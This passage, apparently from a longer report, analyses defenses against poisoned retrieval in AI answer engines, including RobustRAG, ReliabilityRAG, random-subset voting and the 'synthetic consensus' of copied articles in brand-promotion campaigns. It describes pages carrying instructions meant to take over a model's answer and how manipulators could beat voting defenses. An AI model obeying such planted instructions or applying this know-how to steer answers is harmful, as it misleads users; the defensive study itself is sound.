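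*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a system called RobustRAG. Counting votes is harder with sentences than with numbers, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore picks out keywords from the separate answers and counts how many answers contain each one. It then gives the model the most common keywords, without the pages, and asks for a final answer.

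Xiang and colleagues focused on the case of one poisoned page among ten. On questions about recent news, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for a system that read all the pages together. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that it would stay right whatever the poisoned page contained, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defense worked. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The 38% figure is safer to rely on, because randomized image classifiers also did well against known attacks until someone designed stronger attacks.

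In the ten-page example, a manipulator may need six pages instead of one to win the vote. At a dollar a post, six pages still cost only about six dollars. The main expense is getting all six into the ten pages that the system retrieves, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Giving more weight to trusted pages

RobustRAG ignores the order of the search results because Xiang and colleagues think manipulators can influence it. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that a defense should instead use the order, because search engines have fought spam for more than two decades and a high rank is therefore hard to fake.

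Their system also answers from each page separately. It then checks every pair of answers for contradictions and keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The model then reads the pages in that group together, so it loses less detail than it would with a list of keywords.

In the shoe example, the system would keep the eight unpoisoned pages. If five pages were poisoned, the two groups would be the same size, and the system would keep the one with the top-ranked page. If six were poisoned, it would keep those six.

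The table shows accuracy on the questions about recent news, using GPT-4o-mini. The poisoned page contained instructions meant to take over the model's answer.

| Method | No attack | Top page of ten poisoned | Last page of ten poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all pages together | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The gap was larger with a weaker model, Mistral-7B. When the last page was poisoned, accuracy was 12% if the model read all the pages together and 60% with ReliabilityRAG. ReliabilityRAG was also much better than RobustRAG at writing short biographies, because keywords lose too much information for that task.

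Shen and colleagues prove that with many pages, the chosen group almost certainly contains no poisoned page as long as at most a fifth of the pages are poisoned and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. With a perfect checker, the system can tolerate any share of poisoned pages below half.

These guarantees assume that a poisoned page contradicts the honest ones. That is reasonable for a fact such as a shoe's weight, but not for recommendations. The report that listed the fake Austin restaurant also listed several real ones, without any contradiction. If the checker treats different recommendations as compatible, the fake restaurant stays in the answer. If it treats them as contradictory, the honest pages also contradict one another. A keyword count would probably drop a restaurant that only one page mentions, even if it is real and good.

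The value of rank is also doubtful when the public can write on high-ranked pages, because a comment on a popular thread gets the thread's rank. Weighting by rank works better against people who have to build up their own pages.

### Random subsets of pages

Checking every possible group takes too long when there are many pages. For 50 pages, Shen and colleagues instead draw two at random, have the model answer from those two, and repeat this 20 times. They then look for the largest set of answers that agree. Each page is 90% as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it.

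With these odds, the top page appears in about four of the 20 draws on average, while the last page appears in at least one draw for only about one question in 44.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system answered 77% of the recent-news questions correctly both without an attack and with the last page poisoned, and 69% with the top page poisoned. The weighting protects well against manipulators who can reach only the lower ranks, but less well against those who can reach the top.

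The size of each subset matters a great deal. Suppose two of ten pages are poisoned, and one poisoned page is enough to control any answer based on it.

| Pages in each subset | Subsets with a poisoned page |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 100% |

When a manipulator controls a fifth of the pages, a vote over many subsets gives the right result if each subset has one or two pages, because most answers are unaffected. With three pages per subset, she controls most of the answers. Larger subsets let the model combine facts from different pages, but each poisoned page also appears in more of them.

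*PRA-RAG* (2026) uses subsets of three texts. Its standard test has eight retrieved texts, one of them poisoned, so about 38% of subsets contain the poisoned text. With two poisoned texts, 64% would contain at least one. The method combines numerical representations of the texts instead of counting finished answers, so a poisoned text may not control its whole subset, although the table assumes it does.

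### Do changing answers already protect users?

AI systems often give different answers to the same question, which randomizes their output to some degree. There is little direct evidence on how much the answers change. Tang and colleagues asked each assistant every question three times, and in 71% of cases either all three answers named the client or none did. If each answer had independently had a 52% chance of naming the client, this would have happened only about 25% of the time. Most of the variation was therefore between questions and assistants, not between runs.

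Some tools seem to return to the same sources far more reliably than others. Once Grok had cited an article on the Cactus Gravity Protocol, 94% of its later answers also cited one, compared with 35% for ChatGPT. The questions were worded differently and asked over several days, so the variation in citations was not necessarily all random.

Even large variation between answers would be a poor defense. If a brand appears in half of the answers, the manipulator reaches half of the customers and loses nothing from the other half. As with a noisy search ranking, the variation makes only small improvements hard for her to detect. If her articles raise the share of answers that name her brand from 10% to 50%, she can reliably detect this by asking the system roughly 17 times before she publishes them and 17 times afterward.

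Variation in answers can help manipulators by making them harder to catch. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese government research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that an answer may be wrong today and normal again tomorrow, which makes evidence hard to collect.

### When many pages are really one

Votes and random draws are both designed for cases where corrupting one source doesn't affect the others. On the web, copies of one article can easily appear as many separate sources. In the network that Tang and colleagues studied, articles from the video site Bilibili reappeared under the same title on Baidu's publishing platform 1,394 times, about half the time within an hour.

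One campaign used 1,185 articles from 188 accounts to promote a bicycle brand as the "king" of road bikes. When Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the slogan in their titles. If all 51 repeat the campaign's claim, at least three of five references drawn at random from the 98 would repeat it about 54% of the time. Even a fair draw would then be almost useless as a defense, because about half of the pool would already repeat the claim.

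Lian calls this "synthetic consensus", meaning that many sources seem to agree but all come from the same place. The obvious remedy is to count copies as one vote. In the shoe example, if the six poisoned pages are copies of one article, the truth would win four to one instead of losing six to four. But manipulators can reword their articles. The bicycle campaign used 716 different titles, so removing articles with identical titles would have cut it by only about 40%.

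Honest publishers copy too, and if the four honest pages all took the shoe's weight from the same press release, merging copies would leave one vote on each side. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, simulated ranking contests in which language models rewrote pages to climb the results. The pages became even more alike than those in an earlier contest between students. People in such contests tend to copy whatever ranked highest last time, so honest publishers may imitate a manipulated page that reaches the top, and each imitation would add a vote for its claim.

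An operator could instead count votes by who controls the pages. Tang and colleagues argue that checking the text isn't enough and that defenses also need to look at accounts and platforms. For example, accounts that post about the same obscure brand in the same weeks probably work together and could share one vote. The publishing platform can see more of this activity than an AI company can, although in Baidu's case they are the same company.

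Another option is to trust some kinds of publisher more than others. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek relies mainly on government websites, registered company sites, authoritative reports and central media. The official said it uses other licensed news outlets as supporting evidence and treats accounts without news credentials as high-risk. DeepSeek had the smallest share of pages linked to the network's clients in Tang and colleagues' study, and it never cited Liu and colleagues' planted articles. These findings fit the official's account but don't prove it. DeepSeek's 20 most-cited sites also make up a smaller share of its citations than those of any other tool Liu and colleagues tested, so an article planted on a popular site may have been less likely to be cited anyway.

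Such a ranking makes it harder for a small new website to be considered, even if its information is correct. It also gives manipulators a reason to buy their way into the trusted group. An employee of one firm told the newspaper that it already pays news websites to carry its clients' articles, because AI systems give established media more weight.
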